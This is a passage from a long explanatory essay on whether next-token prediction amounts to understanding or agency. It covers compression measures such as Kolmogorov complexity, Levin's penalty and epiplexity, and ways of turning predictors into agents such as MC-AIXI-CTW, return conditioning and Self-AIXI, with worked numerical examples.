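Real authors are more complicated, but he thinks the same reasoning applies. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to estimate what else someone who holds this rare belief would think. He also cites a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the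 prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so changing the apparent author was enough to change the answers.

Andreas says his evidence covers only "narrow slices" of belief and desire. A GPT-3 model wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then had the narrator say that she always made it for them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the example is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can write fluent sentences without keeping track of a consistent author.

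The pseudonymous writer janus calls a model that learns to predict its data a "simulator", and distinguishes it from the characters it simulates. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern every animal's movements without sharing any animal's goals. Yudkowsky rejects the word, but a commenter on his essay replies that "GPT" refers to two things, one of which is rightly called a simulator. The disagreement may be mostly about words. A trained network only gives probabilities for the next token. A program that repeatedly picks a token using those probabilities and adds it to the text can produce a long conversation between several characters, and calling that process a simulation seems fair.

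### Modelling a goal, imitating its pursuit and having it

Suppose a butler in a novel wants to inherit a fortune. A reader models his goal by working out what he wants and using this to predict what he'll do. An actor imitates his pursuit of the goal by saying and doing what the butler would. Only the butler has the goal, and he will look for another plan if one fails.

A predictor can model the butler's goal, and a program that samples from the predictor can imitate him. But if the clues suggest that the police will catch him, log loss rewards the predictor for giving his arrest a high probability. The same network could predict the detective, who wants him caught. So even if the argument from prediction succeeds, it shows only that the predictor represents goals. Sutskever recognised this limitation. He told Huang that learning to predict text doesn't specify how people want the network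 to behave, and that doing so takes a second stage of training.

Imitation can still have real consequences. If someone connects the imitated butler to a bank account, the transfers he orders will move real money. People can get useful actions from a sequence predictor in the same way, by connecting its output to a real system.

Knowing a system's training task also doesn't tell us what goes on inside it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that at one level people also predict their next sensory inputs. Yet we don't conclude that people want only accurate predictions. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* adds that a model's output can become part of its successor's training text. If a model finds a good way to explain a formula and people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next round of training will reinforce whatever produced it.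 This favours computations that make the world's text more like their own output, much as choosing the most accurate forecaster of bank failures could favour one that causes them. But it doesn't follow that the model represents this effect or aims at it.

### What the lowest loss requires

The third premise is that a predictor has to represent the beliefs, aims and causes behind a text. Strictly, it only needs the information that helps predict what comes next. To predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, for instance, you need to know how many heads and tails have come up, but not their order or why the coin is biased. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that such a summary is enough for the best possible prediction of the next token. It also finds that the data determine the summary only up to a reversible transformation, so the summary needn't look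 like a list of beliefs and desires.

In Andreas's encyclopedia, a liar who pretended to believe the A set would write the same articles as a sincere A-type author, so a perfect predictor wouldn't need to tell them apart. In real text, liars sometimes confess or contradict themselves, so the difference matters more for prediction. The premise is therefore plausible to the extent that aims and causes affect the text. Theorems and experiments on causal knowledge help show how far this holds.

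Even then, the conclusion applies to a near-optimal predictor, and real models may fall well short of that. Models are usually trained to predict each token of a real text from the correct tokens before it. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) find that this method can fail to produce an accurate predictor on certain tasks.

### What the culprit's name is worth

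The detective novel also shows how little log loss may reward the inference that matters most. With ten equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit with certainty saves log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. At one bit per character, which is close to the Hutter Prize record, a novel of 450,000 characters takes roughly 450,000 bits, so solving the mystery shortens the code by less than 0.001%.

A tiny improvement in predicting common words saves more bits. Suppose "the" occurs 4,500 times in the novel. Raising its predicted probability from 50% to 50.04% each time would save about 5 bits.

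A predictor could save part of the 3.3 bits without following the clues. If it can use the conventions of detective fiction to rule out seven of the ten suspects, it saves 1.7 bits, more than half of the total.

Sutskever's example understates the value of understanding the plot, since someone who suspects the culprit early can also predict that person's lies and evasions. But most words don't depend on who the culprit is. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model can still predict the next token correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of any alternative. It finds that a short stretch is usually enough. The measurement includes only tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently from the full context, so it may leave out the hardest inferences, such as the culprit's name.

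### Small savings that recur

Defenders can answer that large-scale training does find small savings if they recur often enough. On a few novels, chance variation would hide an improvement of 0.001%, but over millions of texts the average gain is easier to detect. Under minimum description length, a method for solving mysteries that took a million bits to describe would have saved that many bits after about 300,000 novels. It could do so sooner if it also helped to predict news stories, court reports and emails, where it is often useful to know who is lying or what somebody wants.

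The best early evidence comes from product reviews. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. As Andreas reports, they found a single unit whose value indicated whether a review was favourable and predicted a simplified good-or-bad rating with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the unit at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding attitude. A reviewer's attitude affects words throughout the review, so a predictor that infers it can predict many of those words better.

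This is true of context in general. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as if someone first drew a hidden context and then chose words that suited it. If a story takes place in a bar, a three-course menu is still unlikely long after the word "bar" last appeared.

Training on more text can also make up for the evidence being indirect. Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, but a network can be trained on trillions, so it can learn things that text reveals only slowly.

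The reply is most convincing for features such as attitude and authorship, which affect many words in almost every document. It is weaker for difficult inferences that matter once in a long book, because a network with limited capacity can often save more bits by predicting common phrases better. Sutskever himself no longer seems to expect scale alone to be enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow.

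## Does the shortest description matter when computation is limited?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so two programs of the same length that print the same string count equally, even if one takes a second and the other a trillion years. But a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event, and an intelligent system has limited time to find its predictive rules and to run them. The shortest description of some data can take too long to find or too long to run.

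### A short program that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator with 3,000 bits of code stretches a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The code and the seed together describe the whole string in about 3,300 bits. Solomonoff's mixture would therefore have a total log loss of at most about 3,300 bits on the string, and would predict most of it almost perfectly.

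A real predictor would have to work out the seed. There are about 10^77 possible seeds, and a computer that had tested 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10^41. If the generator is secure, no feasible shortcut does noticeably better than guessing. The predictor can then only give each bit a probability of 1/2, so its code is a billion bits long. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

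The program that generates the string is hard to find, but it runs fast, and anyone who has the seed can produce the string in seconds. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the string therefore still counts as simple even if we consider only programs that run quickly.

### A short program that nobody can run

In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter asks how small the Wikipedia file could get in principle. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state, a short program could simulate all of it, including the people who wrote Wikipedia. About 100 more bits would locate the file in the simulation, and roughly 10,000 would interpret and print it. The total might be only a few kilobytes, tens of thousands of times smaller than the prize's current record.

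Hutter offers this as a thought experiment. If quantum events are truly random, the program would also need bits to record the chance events that affected the text. Even without that problem, no computer inside the universe could finish the simulation in time for the result to be useful.

The example also counts against Hutter's claim that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should understand the knowledge in it. The program in the example would contain the laws of physics and an address, but no grammar, history or geography. The simulated people would understand those subjects while the program ran, but someone who had only the program could not use it to answer a question about France.

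### Charging for time

Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds a penalty for running time. For a string x, it is

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. This exchange rate makes sense for a search through all programs, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Levin's complexity is roughly the logarithm of the time such a search would take to find the string.

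A logarithmic penalty for running time would be tiny in a compression contest, though. Hutter calculates that a compressor that took 30 days instead of one second would incur a penalty of only 21 bits, less than three bytes. Under the same rule, a contestant who made the archive three bytes smaller could take about 190,000 years instead of 100 hours and get the same score.

Levin's penalty makes little difference to either example. Even if the simulation of the universe took 10^1000 steps, its penalty would be about 3,300 bits (roughly 400 bytes), so it would still beat every archive anyone has made. If the generator took 100 billion steps to produce its string, the penalty would be 37 bits.

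Hutter says that a practical penalty on running time would have to be much stronger. The Hutter Prize instead limits programs to about 100 hours on one processor core with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Without a limit, a contestant could get closer and closer to the smallest possible archive by trying every program. Hutter also notes that some people think the definition of intelligence itself should include time and memory.

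Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to prediction. Its main assumption, stated in *The New AI*, is that the strings no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. To calculate the prior, a computer runs programs in phases. Phase i has a weight of 2^(−i) and lets a program of ℓ bits run for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Longer or slower programs first finish in later phases, which have less weight.

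Suppose two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and takes a million steps, and the other is 14 bits long and takes a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 16 times the weight of the longer one. Under the speed prior, the shorter program first finishes in phase 30 and the longer one in phase 24, so the longer program gets about four times the weight.

Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the speed prior can be computed to any chosen accuracy. But *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls running every program for every amount of time "somewhat impractical" and uses a version with fixed limits. The prior wouldn't help much with the generator either, because the computer would still have to try an enormous number of seeds.

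It also makes the strong assumption that whatever produced our data did so quickly. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber accepts the odd consequence that the universe has at most a 50% chance of lasting beyond the history that the current phase can compute.

Charles Bennett's logical depth also uses running time, but to measure how much computation went into an object. A string's depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A billion zeros are shallow, and so are a billion coin tosses, because the shortest program for the tosses just prints them. If the shortest program for Wikipedia were a simulation of the universe, Wikipedia would be extremely deep. Depth does not measure how much an observer with a limited computer could learn from an object.

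### Information that an observer can use

Encrypting a document doesn't destroy the information in it, but makes it useless to someone without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

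H_V(Y) is the shortest average code length for Y that any predictor in V can achieve without X as input, and H_V(Y|X) is the shortest that any predictor in V can achieve with X as input.

Suppose an encrypted letter reveals whether a meeting will take place, and you think the chance is 50%. Without the letter, the answer takes one bit to encode. If you can't break the encryption, it still takes one bit after you see the letter, so the letter contains no usable information for you, but it contains one bit for someone with the key. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, decrypting a text increases its usable information. If V, the set of functions a reader can use to predict the answer, includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information.

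Usable information can also depend on which item is used to predict the other, as with Yudkowsky's primes and their product. In Shannon's theory, the code lengths for a pair add up to the same total whichever item comes first, but Xu and colleagues say that this rule does not hold in general for usable information.

Their definition fits the generator much better than Kolmogorov's does. But Finzi and colleagues object that it limits the time for using a predictor but not the time for finding one. It also measures how unpredictable the data remain, not how much an observer had to learn to predict the rest.

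### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues define a quantity they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure what an observer has to learn. They consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and generate samples, within T steps. From these, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The first term is the program's length and the second is the average code length of the data under that program, so this is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and represents the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, and represents what still looks like noise to that observer.

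Finzi and colleagues prove that almost all of a secure generator's output counts as noise and almost none as structure. They define epiplexity, their measure of structure, as an average over everything the generator might produce from a random seed. If the definition applied to one known string, the best program could have the seed built in and use it to reproduce the string. The proof assumes that secure generators exist and concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so it doesn't establish that any particular 256-bit generator is secure.

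Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method, which uses sequential coding, measures the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits a token to 2 bits over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. If the loss never falls, or drops to its final value at once, the area is close to zero. A stricter method trains a second network on the first one's output and counts the bits needed to guide it. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets similarly. Both methods count the computation used for training as well as for prediction.

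In one experiment, the researchers used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits can specify any one of them. The researchers trained language-model networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and measured three rules on 100 million tokens.

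| Rule | How training went | Noise | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss soon reached its final value | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost the same length and take the same time to run, so neither Kolmogorov's measure nor Levin's would differ much between them. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and rule 30 produces output that the networks couldn't distinguish from noise. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide, and a network can learn to recognise them without following every cell.

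A predictor may also need methods that the process behind the data never used. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of the 32 starting cells from the network. The program that produced the data only had to apply rule 30 four times, but the network had to work out what the hidden cells could have been. As the number of hidden cells increased, the network's estimated epiplexity rose and the computation it needed grew exponentially. This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

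Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data, using about five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most structure. The images had the most information in total but the least structure, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

They estimated the learnable structure in larger datasets from published measurements of how loss falls with training. Their formula and figures imply that a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, of such structure for networks with ample computing power, which is about 3% of the total information. The estimate is rough because it uses the simpler method, but it is millions of times larger than the few kilobytes that might be enough for a computer able to simulate the universe.

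### How much there is to learn from the rules of chess

The rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes to write down. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, so with unlimited computation the best strategy contains very little information. With realistic computation, the program could not finish the search needed to choose its first move.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Finzi and colleagues say that its networks have tens of millions of parameters. That number is probably an overestimate of how much AlphaZero learned, since a network can store the same knowledge in many ways. But it learned tactics, long-term strategy and the value of pieces, none of which appears in the rules. Computation turned the rules, a short description of chess, into a much longer description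 that a player can use during a game.

The researchers tested this kind of learning by training networks on records of human games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. A short program can convert either format into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. But it is easy to work out the final position from the moves and hard to work out the moves from the final position. With enough training, the second format had a longer code length and a higher estimated epiplexity than the first.

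The team then trained ten-million-parameter versions of both networks on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen positions first was considerably better at judging which side was ahead. This shows that a longer code can come from a harder prediction task from which a network learns more. It doesn't show that a worse compressor learned more, because the networks had different things to predict. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to it.

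The short description can become the best again when an observer has enough computation. In another test with rule 54, some networks predicted a row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth step. With little computation, the direct networks had the shorter total description, probably because they learned how the moving shapes interact. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, likely because these networks had learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual, and expect that more computation will generally reveal more structure in natural data.

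### Charging for the size of the model

The Hutter Prize limits running time but counts every byte of the program. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that counting the program's size excludes the models that are most useful today. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) per byte of text. The larger model has to encode about 800 terabytes of text before its savings exceed its extra size. On the prize's one-gigabyte file, it would save only 1.25 megabytes. No program larger than about 111 megabytes could beat the current record, even if it predicted every character perfectly.

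Hutter's answer is sequential coding, which keeps the network's parameters out of the archive. He says large networks have achieved the best code lengths on the file this way, but are too slow for the prize. Gwern gives the example of Fabrice Bellard's network with 56 million parameters, which used a graphics processor to beat CMIX, a leading conventional compressor. But sequential training saves space by taking more time. The network also starts the file untrained, so it can't use anything it might have learned from other text.

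A longer test would reduce the problem. If the text came to 50 terabytes, Gwern's larger model would offset its extra size by saving 0.16 bits per byte. He proposes scoring contestants on future Wikipedia edits, with no penalty for model size but a limit on the computation used for prediction. Contestants would also receive the current champion's predictions, so they would score only by improving on them. This would make the contest more relevant to current AI, but it would no longer account for the knowledge and training that went into a model. Chollet could therefore object that developers were raising their scores just by adding more of either.

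Hutter and Gwern agree that a practical test needs some limit on computation. Under such a limit, the best description depends on how much time and memory the system has, and it may be far longer than the shortest one that exists. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor target for a real system. A program that simulated the universe would be much closer to the shortest description of Wikipedia than any current language model is, but it would be much less useful for answering questions.

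A weaker version of the claim that intelligence requires compression still holds. Any system that predicts well has to use regularities it can find and apply with the resources it has. Code length can still be a fair way to compare systems that compress the same data with similar computation and prior knowledge.

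## Can a sequence predictor be turned into an agent?

AIXI joins a predictor to a planner, but neither can run on a real computer. A predictor that can run on one can be turned into an agent in two main ways. The first is to use the predictor to simulate the results of different actions, and search for the action with the best results. The second is to train the predictor on records of past behaviour, then use it to predict which actions usually come before a high total reward.

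### Searching through simulated futures

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) present what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces Solomonoff's mixture with context tree weighting, and replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures at random.

Context tree weighting predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. One model might use only the last bit, while another might also use the bit before that whenever the last one was 0. For each context, a model counts how often a 1 came next and estimates its probability as (ones + ½)/(total + 1). After three 1s and no 0s, this gives 3.5/4, or 87.5%. The method averages over every model that looks back at most D bits, weighting each by 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits needed to describe which contexts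 the model uses. This average is a miniature version of Solomonoff's mixture. The number of models grows roughly as 2^(2^D), but they overlap so much that the work per bit grows only in proportion to D. Arithmetic coding can turn this predictor, like any other, into a compressor. The agent's actions appear in the contexts, but the agent doesn't update its counts on them, so the predictor never learns to predict actions.

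To choose an action, the agent runs hundreds or thousands of simulations from its current situation. In each one, the search picks the actions, and the predictor randomly generates observations and rewards according to the probabilities it assigns them. The search favours actions that have done well so far, but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. An action tried 4 times gets a bonus four times as large as one tried 64 times. When a simulation enters a situation the search hasn't reached before, the search picks the remaining actions at random, then includes the total reward in the averages for the actions along the way. With enough simulations, these averages converge on the values that AIXI's alternating maxes and sums would give for the same predictor.

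Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, poker with three cards, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze. The agent had to learn how each one worked. On eight of them it came close to the best possible average reward, although it needed five million rounds for the poker game. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

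One of their comparisons shows what the search contributes. In a problem called Extended Tiger, the agent sits facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other hiding gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the gold's door gains 30. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time, but it only works while the agent is sitting, and the agent has to stand up before it can open a door. Opening a door at random loses 35 points on average. If the agent listens twice and gets the same answer, that answer is 97% likely to be right, and opening the other door gains about 26 points on average.

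Veness and colleagues kept the predictor, its experience and the number of simulations the same, but replaced the tree search with a planner that simulates each possible next action followed only by random actions.

| Problem | Average reward with tree search | Average reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger (no need to stand) | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.20 |
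| Three-card poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Extended Tiger, the simpler planner did about as well as an agent that only sat and listened, probably because standing up has a very low expected reward if later actions are assumed to be random. An equally good predictor therefore produced a good agent with one planner and a useless one with the other. But in the other problems the difference was small or zero. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

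The agent also needed a rule for exploring. AIXI takes the value of new information into account when it plans, but MC-AIXI-CTW can't plan far enough ahead to do this well, so it sometimes acted at random while it was learning. In seven of the nine problems, at least 99% of its earliest actions were random.

### Planning with a video predictor

Veness and colleagues warned that their predictor couldn't handle real images or sound, but neural networks can. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta network that learns from video and can then help control a robot. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the network first trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of it. It then trained on fewer than 62 hours of robot video so that its predictions would depend on the robot's actions. A planner given a series of subgoals could use those predictions to choose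 actions for a robot arm. The arm could grasp and move objects in new environments without rewards or task-specific training.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn much of what it needs to know by watching video, since the network was trained on about 16,000 times as much ordinary video as robot video. But the link between actions and their results came from the robot data, and people still had to provide the subgoals and the planner.

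V-JEPA 2 also doesn't fit the compression view very well. It predicts an internal summary of the missing video rather than the pixels, so nobody could reconstruct the original from its predictions. *World Models* describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. A lossless compressor has to encode the exact movement of every leaf outside the window, which makes no difference to a robot picking up a cup. Finzi's measurements of images suggested that most of the bits in visual data may encode irrelevant details like these.

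### Asking what comes before success

Return conditioning gets actions from a predictor without a search. A network is trained on records of past behaviour, such as games played by people or programs, in which each moment is labelled with the total reward still to come (the return). It learns to predict the next action from the history and that label. To use the network as an agent, you enter a high return, and it predicts what a player who went on to achieve that return would do next. If you ask for 10 points and the first action earns 3, you then ask for 7.

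*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made this approach popular by using a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The paper reported that this method matched or beat the leading methods that learn from fixed records without modelling the environment. The tests included Atari video games, simulated robots and a task in which the player must pick up a key long before reaching the door it opens.

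The Trajectory Transformer, from the same year, combines the two routes. According to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), it also treats the records as a sequence of tokens, but chooses actions with beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and extends them.

Return conditioning treats the reward as just another item in the sequence, so the same training that produces a language model appears to produce an agent. This makes it attractive to anyone who thinks prediction is enough.

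### Why return conditioning can choose a bad gamble

Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of only 1. The records contain both actions equally often, and someone asks the predictor for a return of 10.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what an ideal predictor will do with unlimited records. By Bayes' rule,

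P(action | return) = P(action) × P(return | action) / P(return).

A return of 10 occurs in 5% of the records. For the safe action the formula gives 0.5 × 0/0.05 = 0, and for the gamble it gives 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1.

| Return requested | Probability of safe action | Probability of gamble | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor's answer is correct, because everyone in the records who got 10 had gambled. A better predictor would give the same answer. But looking only at what the winners did leaves out everyone who gambled and lost. A planner could use the same records to predict the average return from each action, which is 5 for the safe action and 1 for the gamble, and choose the safe action.

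In this case, asking for 5 instead of 10 solves the problem, if someone knows to ask for it. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no request works. In a version with numbers filled in, a good action earns 1 point 90% of the time, a bad one earns 1 point 10% of the time, and both earn nothing otherwise. The people in the records chose the good action only 10% of the time. A return of 1 is then equally likely to have come from either action (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so an agent asked for 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2. It averages 0.5 points, when always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 makes it choose the bad action almost every time.

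Both examples can be fixed before training by replacing the return in each record with the average return for the action that the person took. All the gambles, including the lucky ones, are then labeled 1 and the safe actions 5, so asking for the highest label selects the safe action. In the other example, it selects the good action. But this requires estimating how good each action is, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid. When there are many steps, the average also depends on what the agent will do later. Dynamic programming, the standard approach in reinforcement learning, handles this by calculating the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

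### The conditions under which it works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions. The requested return has to occur in a fraction of at least α of the records from every starting situation. Each action has to have a predictable result, with exceptions no more often than a small probability ε. And the request has to fall by exactly the reward received at each step. If the task lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, the agent's average return then falls short of the request by at most

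ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a ten-step task where one record in 20 has the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.22 points if an action has an unexpected result one time in 10,000. If it has one time in 100, the limit rises to 22 points, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. If chance plays no part after the start, the limit is zero, and asking for the best achievable return produces the best possible behaviour.

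But this guarantee assumes unlimited records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task whose results don't depend on chance, in which the people in the records took the most rewarding action only one time in ten. Long runs of good actions are so rare that, for a task of 20 steps, the method would need around ten billion records to learn the better choice at the start. Dynamic programming needs only records of the individual steps.

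For the same reason, return conditioning has trouble combining parts of different records. Suppose some drivers travel from A to B and then turn back, while others travel from C through B to a prize. No driver has gone from A to the prize, so no record matches a request to reach the prize from A. Dynamic programming would combine the records, learning from the first group that A leads to B and from the second that B is valuable.

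In the experiments, dynamic programming beat return conditioning on most of the standard datasets, especially on mazes in which the agent had to join parts of different routes. Return conditioning did well on human demonstrations of moving a pen with a robot hand, which were good but too few for some of the other methods.

Researchers have since developed many variants. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* describes one in which the network keeps learning from its own actions and is rewarded for varying them. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses return conditioning to target several kinds of return at once. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the difficulty of joining records the method's central limitation. A return-conditioned agent needs past behaviour that includes some success, and someone who knows how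 much success to ask for.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

An even simpler way to get actions from a predictor is to train it on an expert's behaviour and have it do whatever the expert would probably do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can go wrong even when the predictor is perfect.

One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it never sees what the expert was told. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

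When the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then adds "opened box 1" to its history as though the expert had done it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which they write as do(box 1). It means that the model chose the box without the expert's information, so the choice says nothing about where the prize is. The two calculations differ only in the probabilities they use for the prize's location:

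- Treating the action as the expert's: P(prize | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- Treating it as an intervention: P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The delusion can also lock the model into bad behaviour. Suppose the right box pays out 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, and the model chooses repeatedly. If it treats its first choice as the expert's, it will stay with that box forever, because the expert always knew the right box and never switched. Half the time, it will be stuck with the wrong one. With the correction, the model learns from the payouts but not from its own choices. If box 1 pays out four times in ten tries, the probability that it is the right box falls to 31%. The model then chooses box 1 with that probability, and it will eventually settle on the right box. This is Thompson sampling, the exploration method that might have helped the agent in the room with the unopened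 door.

A predictor can't tell from the records alone when the correction applies. In a different game, a host might wait for someone to open a box and then slip the prize into it. The records would be the same as the expert's, with a prize every time, so a predictor would get the same log loss on both. But someone who picked a box at random would find the prize half the time in the expert's game and every time in the host's. As Ortega and colleagues point out, working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

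They link return conditioning to the same mistake. Asking for a return of 10 makes the predictor act as if this gamble were certain to win, just as copying the expert made it act as if it had information about where the prize was.

The delusion matters less when the model has access to everything the expert used. A model that copies chess moves, for instance, has the whole board as input. Hidden information is common in conversation, however. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its own guess about the menu after a customer has corrected it. They show that training can also teach the difference, if the model gets ordinary feedback on its observations and is told, for each of its own actions, what the expert would have done instead. This requires an expert who can comment on situations created by the model's actions.

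AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW avoid the problem by design, because they treat actions as inputs and never as evidence about the world.

### Predicting your own actions

Search takes a lot of computation, but an agent may need less search if it can predict what it will do. Veness and colleagues tried a version of this by training a context-tree predictor on the actions their search chose, then using its predictions in place of the random actions at the end of each simulation. The agent then did better in a maze, and they saw similar results in the other problems they tried.

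Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the idea further. It uses one mixture to predict the environment and another to predict its own actions. For each available action, it predicts the total reward from taking that action and then following its predicted behavior. It takes the action with the highest predicted total. The self-predictor learns from this choice, so its later predictions include the improvement.

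Suppose an agent can give up 3 points to enter a room with four doors. One door gives 8 points, the others give nothing, and the agent knows which one gives the points. AIXI would plan to enter and open the right door, for a net gain of 5. Self-AIXI might initially predict that it would open a door at random. Entering would then be worth 8 × 1/4 − 3 = −1, so it would stay outside. If it were ever in the room, though, it would compare the doors and open the right one. Suppose its self-predictor starts with a count of one for each door. A single visit would raise its probability for the right door from 1/4 to 2/5, and entering would then be worth 8 × 2/5 − 3 = 0.2. The agent would now choose to enter, and the predicted net gain would get closer to 5 with each visit.

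This replaces deep search with learning and one comparison at each step. The self-predictor learns each improvement and the next comparison builds on it, so the agent behaves as if it were planning further and further ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing what strategy we will follow.

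The example also shows that Self-AIXI needs to explore, because an agent that never entered the room would not find out how well it would behave there. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also argues that Self-AIXI needs to gather the right data, and reports that it does as well as AIXI in the long run under suitable assumptions.

One of those assumptions is hard to satisfy. The self-predictor can learn to predict the agent only if its set of possible policies includes the agent's actual policy. But the agent's policy depends on the self-predictor, so adding the policy to the set may change the policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Catt and colleagues did not prove that their agent met this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls their assumptions unjustified. It proposes a version that sometimes acts at random, and proves that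 this version gets close to the best possible behaviour.

Another solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. Both *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* use one to show that a self-predictor's set of policies can include the agent's own. This makes the theory consistent but doesn't provide a program anyone could run.

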